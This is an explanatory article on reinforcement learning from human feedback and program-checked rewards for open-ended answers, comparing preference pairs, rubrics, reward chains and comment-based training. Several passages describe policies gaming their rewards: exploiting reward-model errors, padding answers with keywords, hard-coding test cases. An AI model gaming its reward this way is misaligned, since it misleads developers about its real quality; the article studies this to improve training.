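# Reinforcement Learning from Human Judgement on Open-Ended Answers

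## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mainly for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no program that can determine the best one. Examples include writing a summary, a piece of advice, a short story or a research plan. The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots, and in 2022 it helped turn language models from text predictors into assistants.

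Suppose someone asks a model to help them write a letter refusing their brother another loan. One answer is a finished letter of six sentences, warm but firm. Another asks whether the brother repaid the last loan, suggests phoning him first, and offers two opening lines to choose from. Both answers are good. A program could count the words in each or check the spelling, but that wouldn't show which answer helps more. A person who reads both can usually say which they would rather have received, though often they can't state the rule behind their choice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage over other techniques in cases like this, where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise.

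### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The pretrained model can continue text plausibly. Given the request about the brother, it might reply, but it might also write another similar request, because advice pages contain many of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

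In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a few thousand prompts, and developers train the model further on these demonstrations, which makes it more likely to give similar answers. The model now reliably replies to the request, but it is still imitating. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. And for some tasks, people can recognise an excellent answer far more easily than they can write one.

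In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying example text. Each answer gets a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever maps situations to actions. Here, the policy can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A video game can give rewards throughout play, but in most work on language models the policy writes a whole answer, gets one reward for it, and moves on to another prompt.

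One common way to turn rewards into policy updates is to compare answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled sixteen answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group average. If four answers receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. The procedure is the same whether the rewards come from a person, a second model or a ten-line script, but open-ended tasks differ from mathematics and code in which of these sources they use.

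### The loop

RLHF gets its rewards from people, indirectly, by going round a loop:

1. Developers take a prompt and have the current policy write two or more answers to it.
2. A rater, meaning a person who compares, scores or criticises model answers, reads them and says which is better. Two answers with such a label make a preference pair.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, which should be higher for the answer that people would prefer.
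4. The policy writes fresh answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the high scorers.
5. Raters judge answers from the updated policy, and the cycle starts again.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the size of each data set they used for this. For supervised fine-tuning, hired contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers at a time on another set of 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human-written answers or human judgements, and the reward model scored all the policy's attempts.

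The fifth step is needed because the policy changes during training. A reward model trained only on the early, clumsy letters to the brother has little basis for scoring a new style that no rater has judged. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained both models roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time with new comparisons of the latest policies' answers. Other teams followed the steps less closely. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing their procedures as they collected labels, so they never repeated a fixed cycle.

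### Why people don't hand out the rewards themselves

If the aim is to please people, the reward model seems unnecessary, since raters could score every answer the policy writes during training.

Reinforcement learning produces too many answers for people to score by hand. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, which took a long project and a large paid workforce to collect. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web account of the same work, reports 1 million episodes of reinforcement learning, each with one summary and one reward. That is about fifteen summaries for every comparison in the data set. At a minute per summary, scoring them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Slow raters would also hold up training, because each update needs its rewards before the next batch of answers can start, and a second run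 with slightly different settings would need a million new scores. A reward model scores an answer in a fraction of a second, and developers can reuse it.

The problem predates chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They used the loop described above, collecting a modest number of judgements, fitting a reward to them, and training against that reward.

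The policy is trained on predictions of what raters would say, and those predictions can be wrong. OpenAI called its reward model only a proxy for human preferences, since it was trained on a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries.

### When a program can do the marking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the policy and the update but takes the reward from a program. The program might check whether the final number in a solution matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. RLVR therefore needs no raters or reward model, but it works only on tasks where someone can write such a check.

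When fixed rules can check an answer, human time no longer limits how many answers can be scored. DeepSeek-AI used such rules to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, scoring about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. Nobody has fixed rules for scoring an open-ended answer like the letter to the brother.

### From Atari to rubrics

Researchers had been trying to train systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the idea work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. The policy had no access to the game's score. A typical choice took three to five seconds. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human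 time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the policy did. With about an hour of such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) extended this work to language, with a model of 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), small even by the standards of the next few years. Training matched the policy to the raters' preferences, which exposed a problem in summarisation. The raters' instructions asked them only to ensure accuracy, so they favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and the policy learned to copy. Partly in response, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models in their 2020 summarisation study, sent comparisons to raters in large batches, and worked much more closely with them. Raters preferred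 the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the original posters.

Each policy had done one narrow job until March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests, using prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's models. Much of this ordinary use was open-ended. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle best, made up about 18%. Raters clearly preferred the answers of the resulting models, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, the model they were built on. A month later, Bai and colleagues described an assistant trained on open conversation, in which the rater saw two replies at every turn and picked the more helpful one. To train ChatGPT, which launched that November, OpenAI used the InstructGPT methods with small changes to the data collection. Trainers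 wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies.

All of this is history now, and the models in these studies were far weaker than today's. The studies still supply much of the detailed evidence on human judgement in training, partly because their developers disclosed so much. In November 2024 not one of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes, came with its post-training data, according to Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*. (Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining.)

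By then attention had shifted to answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT‑4o. People comparing unlabelled answers to open-ended prompts strongly preferred the preview version of o1 for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

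Two months later, Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR for training that gives a reward only when a program has verified the answer. They used it for mathematics and for instructions whose results can be counted, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They ran it last, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI skipped both earlier stages for R1-Zero and trained it only with rule-based rewards, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit those models' errors in large training runs.

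But R1-Zero was weak at writing and general questions, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the full model gained its broader skills. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, rules provided the reward for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models provided it for everything else. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. So a system can follow every step of the RLHF recipe even when people make few or none of the comparisons.

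In 2025, rubrics came into use as another source of reward. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answers to a prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to train policies on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, which a language model used to score the answer. For the letter to the brother, the criteria might be that the answer says no unambiguously, avoids blaming him, and stays open to other kinds of help. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has a single item that a program can check. Gunjal and colleagues placed rubrics between verifiable rewards and preference rankings. With rubrics, people specify in advance what a good answer contains instead of choosing between finished answers. In most of the paper's experiments, however, people contributed only indirectly, because a language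 model wrote the criteria, using reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance.

Researchers were still working on rubrics in late 2026. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, addresses tasks that no program can verify. Developers have also applied rubrics to mathematics, where a check on the final answer alone passes correct results reached by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise the faulty steps.

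## Deciding whether a task needs human judgement or an automatic check

Before paying people to judge answers, a developer has to decide whether a program could judge them instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends making a task checkable by a program if possible. That works well for a sorting function, but it is less clear that it works for the letter to the brother, because a program might check only a small part of what makes the letter good.

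### What changes with the source of the reward

A program takes very little compute to run and always gives the same answer the same score. A reward model doesn't take much compute either. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed training steps for a policy of 3 billion parameters. Compared with random rewards, a reward model made each step about 8% slower, and a set of rules made it 0.7% slower. In RLHF, collecting human comparisons costs more than running the reward model.

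RLHF is also noisy, because the reward model learns from raters who disagree. Program checks are less noisy, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, points out that successes may be rare. Suppose the policy writes sixteen solutions to a hard problem and gets them all wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the group average, so the policy learns nothing from them. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) calls this a long-standing difficulty for RLVR. A reward model would give sixteen letters to the brother sixteen different scores, so the policy would always have something to learn from, though some of it would be noise. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon. They dropped prompts that the policy already solved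 and, in most stages, prompts that it never solved. They also warned that a higher score from their reward model didn't always mean a better answer.

Errors are easier to find in a program's rewards than in a reward model's. Someone can show that a checker passed a wrong solution by solving the problem another way, but the only way to find out that a reward model overrated a letter is to ask people what they think of it. Either way, passing a bad answer is especially harmful because training then makes that answer more likely. *OS-Themis* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, recommends a stricter judge for this reason, even if it rejects a few more good attempts.

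Computer tasks also offer a rare chance to measure the size of such errors, because a rule-based check can run alongside an AI judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a person). In one experiment in *SeekJudge* (2026), the share of attempts that an AI judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 training steps, while the share that satisfied the rules rose by only 5.1. Two other judges had gaps of only 4.2 and 2.9 points, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the judge. Letters have no rule-based check, so a developer would see only the 30-point rise.

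Developers train for less time on learned rewards than on rule-based ones. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. In the final stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

Policies can also game automatic checks. Suppose a developer tests a sorting function on three lists. Code that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one will pass, but it will fail on every other list. In RLHF, the flaw might be a rater's bias. If raters favour longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length and the policy pads its answers. The developer can read the sorting test and add more lists, but can't correct a reward model's bias by editing a line of code. That takes new comparisons or a patch, such as the penalty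 that Chang and colleagues put on over-long answers.

### A scale of checkability

Many tasks fall somewhere between arithmetic, which a program can check, and short stories, which need human judgement. One way to place a task in this range is to ask what someone has to supply before anyone can score an answer.

Ways of judging an answer range from exact checks to human preferences. The strictest checks use an exact answer or a set of tests with exact outputs. A reference answer allows the wording to vary but not the content. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used a small language model to compare answers with references on questions from many fields. The model gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it could find no final answer. A rubric allows answers to differ in content as long as they meet its criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement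 Learning* (2026) emphasises that a rubric score is still a proxy, because the policy learns to satisfy the rubric as the judge applies it. At the far end of the range, people give only an overall preference between finished answers.

| Task | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the whole number that solves a competition problem | Exact answer | One number is right, and a program can compare it with the key. |
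| Write a function that sorts a list | Exact answer | Many programs would do, but each test has one correct output. |
| Explain in a sentence why the Moon has phases | Reference answer | The wording varies, but the facts stay the same. |
| Advise someone who has chest pain | Criteria list | Good answers differ, but doctors can name what each must include, such as when to call an ambulance. |
| Write the letter to the brother | Between criteria list and overall preference | Criteria can rule out a letter that never says no, but can't choose between two letters that meet them all. |
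| Write a short story about a lighthouse | Overall preference | Readers can say which story they prefer, but a list written beforehand would mostly describe competence. |

Whether a task needs human judgement or an automatic check depends on what the developer cares about. If the developer wants readable code, tests cover only part of the task, because a function can pass every test and still be unreadable. If the user wants a poem of exactly twelve lines, a program can count the lines, but someone still has to judge the poem.

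Some methods fall between human judgement and automatic checks. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues start from people's written feedback, which records the reasons for their judgements, and extract principles that have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the code is readable. They then train a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a principle. With the same amount of data, such models can outperform reward models that learn only from overall preferences.

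### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) tried to turn open-ended tasks into tasks with exact answers. A program can't mark an open-ended answer, such as a letter, right or wrong, but it can mark a choice between two answers if someone has already recorded which is better. Their method, VMR-RLVR, relies on this.

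1. The researchers take a preference pair from an existing data set.
2. They put the prompt and both answers into a template, in random order, and ask the policy whether A or B is better.
3. The policy reasons about the two answers and finishes with one letter of the alphabet.
4. A program compares that letter with the recorded preference and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct choices more likely.

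The researchers had about 20,000 pairs, then removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

Here the policy is trained to judge answers, in the hope that this also makes it better at writing them. Training on the questions alone improved its reasoning on open-ended tasks, but its final answers became very short, probably because a single letter was enough to earn the full reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ordinary RLHF with a weight of 0.1, in which a reward model scored full answers to a small sample of prompts.

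They compared the result with RLHF alone, using the same number of training samples and computing budget. On seven open-ended benchmarks, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 37.5 with RLHF to 40.8 with VMR-RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model went from 29.0 to 31.3. A model without built-in reasoning gained only half a point on average and did worse on three of the seven benchmarks.

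The largest gain, 3.3 points, needs careful interpretation because it is an average across benchmarks with different scales. Nearly half of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, which reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. When the researchers used the same prompts for both methods, the gain was 1.75 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra preference labels explained the improvement. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. It scored 33.8, far below VMR-RLVR, which suggests that the labels alone were not enough. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format, because DPO also trained the model on other models'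 answers instead of its own.

The conversion to multiple choice makes the marking automatic, but the correct answers still come from raters' preferences. If a rater chose a letter because it was longer, the longer letter is the correct option. A near-tie counts as much as an obvious choice, and the better of two poor letters is still correct. A policy that guesses earns the reward half the time. The multiple-choice reward also does not score letters that the policy writes. Only the small RLHF component does that, using a reward model trained on preference data.

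### Building checks out of reference answers

Jiang and colleagues at Huawei still had the policy write full answers, but looked for parts of them that a program could check. They call the checks a reward chain because the checks use an ordered series of elements from a reference answer instead of one final result.

In preparation, an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reference answers, listed the key points that any answer should address, and picked out one- or two-word keywords for each point. The keywords made up about 15% of the reference text on average. The model also wrote short Python programs to check style, such as length and formatting, and gave each check a weight.

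During training, a program looks for the keywords in the policy's answer. For each key point, it finds the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more.

Suppose one key point in the letter to the brother is the reason for refusing, and the reference uses "savings", "rent" and "this year" in that order. A letter that uses "rent", then "savings", then "this year" scores 2/3, because at most two of the three are in the right order. A letter that uses all three in the right order and then repeats the whole series scores 3/6. A letter that gives the reason in other words, such as "I have nothing left after the bills until January", scores 0.

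The program averages these scores over the key points to get a content reward, then averages that with the style reward. The researchers used three references for each prompt and scored each key point against whichever reference matched it best. This would help the letter about the bills if one of the other references used similar words.

How the keywords were counted mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the plain share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to fit more of them in. The average score on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly worse than with no content reward. The policy had exploited a flaw in the program's scoring rule, which probably looked reasonable when someone wrote it.

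With the ordered version, the method beat a strong reward model by about two to three points:

| Training method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with reward chains | 31.1 | 39.8 |

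The reinforcement learning runs used 10,000 prompts, and preparing the data cost $21.36 in AI model fees. Much of the improvement seems to come from having good references, though, since imitating ten times as many of them came within about a point of reinforcement learning. Imitation did worse on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where the smaller model averaged 66.6 after learning from 100,000 answers, compared with 70.0 with reward chains.

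A reward chain gives a good answer a high score only if it resembles a reference. If all three references were finished letters to the brother, an answer that began with a question about the last loan would score badly. An answer better than every reference could at most equal their score. Tone affects the score only through the choice of keywords. Jiang and colleagues found that their policy's answers varied in wording about as much as those from reward-model training, so the policy hadn't settled on one stock phrasing. But this doesn't show whether a good answer that took a different approach would score well.

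### How training runs combine the two

Developers of general assistants can combine several kinds of reward. The last stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used rules, reward models, and a reward for the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. People prefer reasoning they can read, and the language reward turned that preference into something a program could count. DeepSeek-AI accepted slightly worse performance to get more readable reasoning.

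Scores from successive versions of the model show what each kind of training added. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. AlpacaEval rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final mixed stage raised AIME only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect the judge's preferences, because DeepSeek-AI had used that benchmark's judging format to label the preference pairs for its reward model.

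In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues follow supervised fine-tuning with seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with reasoning and code and ending with RLHF. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game the reward, putting the easiest to game last so that the policy had the least time to exploit it. Instruction following came early even though an AI judge scored it, because the policy already behaved almost as desired and had little room to exploit the judge.

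The team added RLHF at the end for two reasons. Answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier reward explicitly checked whether the final answer was harmful or incoherent. The RLHF stage raised the win rate on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0, and the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by no more than 1.3 points. GLM-4.5-Air, the official assistant built on the same starting model, still scored higher, at 60.3.

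Chang and colleagues also had poor results with a learned reward on complex prompts. Their reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. In a trial with more complex prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They ended up using simpler conversational prompts for RLHF.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models, using rules or test cases where answers were easy to verify. For other tasks, it stopped using reward models that output a single number and had the policy itself judge answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improved both the policy's judging and its writing. The company then trained one final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. This step replaced the mixed stage it had used before.

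The order of training affects scores. Yin and colleagues trained small models using rewards from a program for mathematics and from a reward model for chat. Training on mathematics first gave the best score on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 83.2%, but an AlpacaEval win rate of only 48.8%. When chat came first, the later mathematics training lowered the win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%. Arena-Hard scores were about 80 with either order, so the evidence that one order is better for open-ended tasks is fairly weak.

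### Has RLVR made human feedback unnecessary?

The success of reasoning models has encouraged the idea that training on checkable problems will improve everything else. Yin and colleagues tested this idea by training the same 4-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the prompts and the reward. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same learning algorithm.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
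|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many fields | Comparison with reference | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a program's rewards raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3 to 29.9, although no reward in that run concerned conversation. But training with a reward model on chat prompts raised it much further. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since a model from earlier work trained on 46 times as many questions with reference answers reached only 30.3. Changing only the reward wasn't enough either, since a reward model applied to mathematics prompts reached 34.3. The policy needed both open-ended prompts and a reward that distinguished good answers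 to them from bad ones.

The model trained on chat did almost as well on this mathematics test as the one trained on mathematics, but it scored lower on the harder AIME problems (11.7% against 14.3%).

AI judges produced all the open-ended scores. A second judge gave much lower win rates, 21.9 for the chat-trained model and 8.9 and 11.4 for the two trained with checkers, but ranked the three in the same order. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Yin and colleagues worked with small models that answered without extended reasoning, so the gap might differ in size for a leading model.

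There is better evidence for the weaker claim that developers no longer need to collect much new human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* relied on another model's labels for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Chang and colleagues collected no new human labels and used a public reward model. However, someone had to assemble the preference data used to train that reward model, so the process still depends on human judgement.

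More human preference data can still help. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports consistent gains from reinforcement learning as the reward model was trained on more human preference pairs. That result is for images and may not apply to text.

People can also contribute before there are any answers to compare. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents at Meta to design benchmarks for other AI agents, an open-ended research task in which a good result is both valid and hard. An agent working alone produced a benchmark on which the test model scored 90 out of 100, which left little room to measure progress. When a researcher wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material for a benchmark about peer review, the model scored 43.5. This comparison is rough because there was only one unaided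 run, and that agent picked its own subject. But when a researcher gave just one sentence of direction for the same peer-review benchmark, the model still scored 84.4.

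## Choosing what to ask people

A developer who needs human judgement must also decide what to ask people to do. Raters could pick their favourite of several answers, score an answer, comment on it or correct it. Each task produces different data, and people tend to make different mistakes in each.

Take the letter to the brother again. Suppose the first answer, the finished letter, contains the sentence "Money has been tight since I lost my job", although the user never mentioned losing a job. The second answer is the one that asks about the last loan. This is what the two answers might get under each form of feedback:

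| Form of feedback | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Choice between two | The letter is better. |
| Ranking | The letter comes first and the questions second, with any further answers placed around them. |
| Score | The letter gets 4 out of 5 and the questions get 3. |
| Yes or no on a named quality | "Does it stick to what the user said?" No for the letter, yes for the questions. |
| Criticism | "The tone is right, but the user never mentioned losing a job. Take that out." |
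| Rewrite | The same letter, with "I've decided not to lend money again" in place of the sentence about the job. |
| Signal from a user | The user copies the letter and leaves without pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. |

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If nine raters in ten would pick the letter, the choice carries only about half a bit, because the developer could have guessed it. The choice also credits the whole letter, including the invented job loss, while the criticism identifies the bad sentence and what to do about it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by calling ordinary rewards evaluative rather than instructive. However, criticism takes longer to write, and most training methods need a number rather than text.

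### Comparing and ranking

When raters choose the better of two answers, many developers also ask how much better it is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Bai and colleagues used the eight-point scale but, like others, trained only on which answer won. The resulting preference pairs can train a reward model or train the policy directly through DPO.

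When raters choose between two answers, a poor one still becomes the preferred example if the other is worse. Raters also give too much weight to an answer's opening, length and formatting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered the pairs of answers by their difference in length and in number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on either.

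Asking raters to rank several answers yields more pairwise comparisons for the same amount of reading. A rater who ranks four answers produces six pairs after reading four texts, while six separate comparisons would mean reading twelve. But the six pairs aren't independent. Four answers have only 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with up to six bits for six independent choices. One misplaced answer can also make several pairs wrong. If a rater wrongly puts the best answer last, three of the six pairs are wrong.

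### Scoring one answer at a time

A score rates a single answer without comparing it to others. Developers can use scores as the reward, train a model to predict them, or turn them into pairs by matching the highest-scored answer with a lower one. The main weakness of scores is calibration, because one person may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking an AI judge to rate answers when training models on open-ended prompts. When the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, two models of 8 billion parameters averaged 35.8 and 63.0 across five benchmarks. When it said whether each answer beat a reference answer from GPT-4o, they averaged 39.9 and 67.0. Some of that advantage may come from having a good reference to compare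 with. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment also can't show how much disagreement between human raters would affect the results.

Yes-or-no questions leave less room for differences in calibration. Two raters may disagree on whether an answer is concise or very concise, but they are more likely to agree that it is concise. Raters can label the whole answer, as with a thumbs up, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train a policy on such labels without paired answers. But a thumbs up doesn't show which quality the rater liked, and asking about a specific quality solves this. Nie and colleagues always asked whether an answer refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase, because those were their models' most frequent failures.

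The drawback is that raters answer only the questions they are given. If those questions cover only refusals and stock phrases, raters won't report the invented job loss. Rubrics reduce this risk by covering many criteria. Another approach is to let raters comment freely and draw the questions from their comments afterwards.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no labels

Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) works this way. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments per answer. More than 7,000 people wrote the comments, each 50 to 250 words long.

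1. A language model reads a comment and lists the qualities it mentions, which the researchers call principles. For each one it records yes, no or partly, and it has to quote the words that support the verdict.
2. A program removes any principle whose quotation doesn't match the comment. The researchers also drop the "partly" verdicts, 13.8% of the total, since nobody can tell whether "partly" means 25% or 75%.
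3. A second model compares the wording of the principles. One survives only if all the other raters of that answer raised something similar.
4. A reward model learns to predict yes or no from the prompt, the answer and the principle.

The third step, by far the strictest, helped cut 1.2 million principles to about 33,000 with distinct meanings. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label for 88.9% of them.

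A comment on the letter might yield "warmth: yes" and "accuracy: no". But if only one of three raters noticed the invented job loss, the third step would delete "accuracy: no". Wang and colleagues accepted such deletions because they had plenty of principles and wanted the remaining ones to be reliable.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability of yes minus the logarithm of the probability of no. If the reward model assigns 80% to yes and 20% to no, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If yes and no are equally likely, the reward is 0.

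Wang and colleagues compared these reward models with one trained on preferences between the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model can recognise correct answers. PrincipleBench, which the team built, also covers other named qualities, such as clarity and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
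| Trained on principles | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Trained on principles, reasons before its verdict | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Part of the advantage comes from telling the model which quality to judge in each part of a test. When the researchers told the model in the middle row to judge every part on accuracy of information, it scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, which still beat the preference model, but by less. Reasoning before judging helped with correctness but hurt on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code, give too much weight to correctness.

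They also used RLBFF to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a newer version of that benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the reward came from the preference model. This comparison overstates how much the form of feedback contributed, because only the RLBFF run used a reward model that reasons.

### Training on comments without a score

RLBFF still ends with a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a wordy but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, trains on the comments themselves:

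1. The policy writes answers, and a commenter responds to each one.
2. Each training example puts the comment first, then the prompt, then the answer. The policy learns to write the answer that earned the comment. Poor answers are useful here too, because they teach the policy what earns a complaint.
3. To get a good answer, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of a new prompt.
4. In later rounds, the policy writes answers under favourable comments, receives fresh comments on them and trains on those. If a letter written to earn praise draws a complaint, the policy learns to associate that letter with the complaint.

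In the ideal case, the result follows Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given a comment, is proportional to the probability that the starting model writes the answer times the probability that the answer would get the comment. Suppose the starting model writes a finished letter 20% of the time and asks questions 80% of the time, and 60% of the letters and 10% of the questions get the comment "I could send this today". The products are 0.12 and 0.08, so when that comment is placed before the answer, the policy writes a finished letter 60% of the time.

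Luo and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% reached by ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores from the same commenter. The policy learned what the comments meant. On one set of 500 problems, it got 68.5% right when given a positive comment first and 17.1% when given a negative one.

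The evidence doesn't yet cover letters and stories, since the tasks were mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments, and in the first stage the researchers also used correct answers to choose what it would comment on. Comments in the style of a casual user worked less well than those in the style of a professional reviewer (32.8% against 35.3% in a smaller setup). Praise for brevity made the answers shorter and shorter until the researchers filtered it out.

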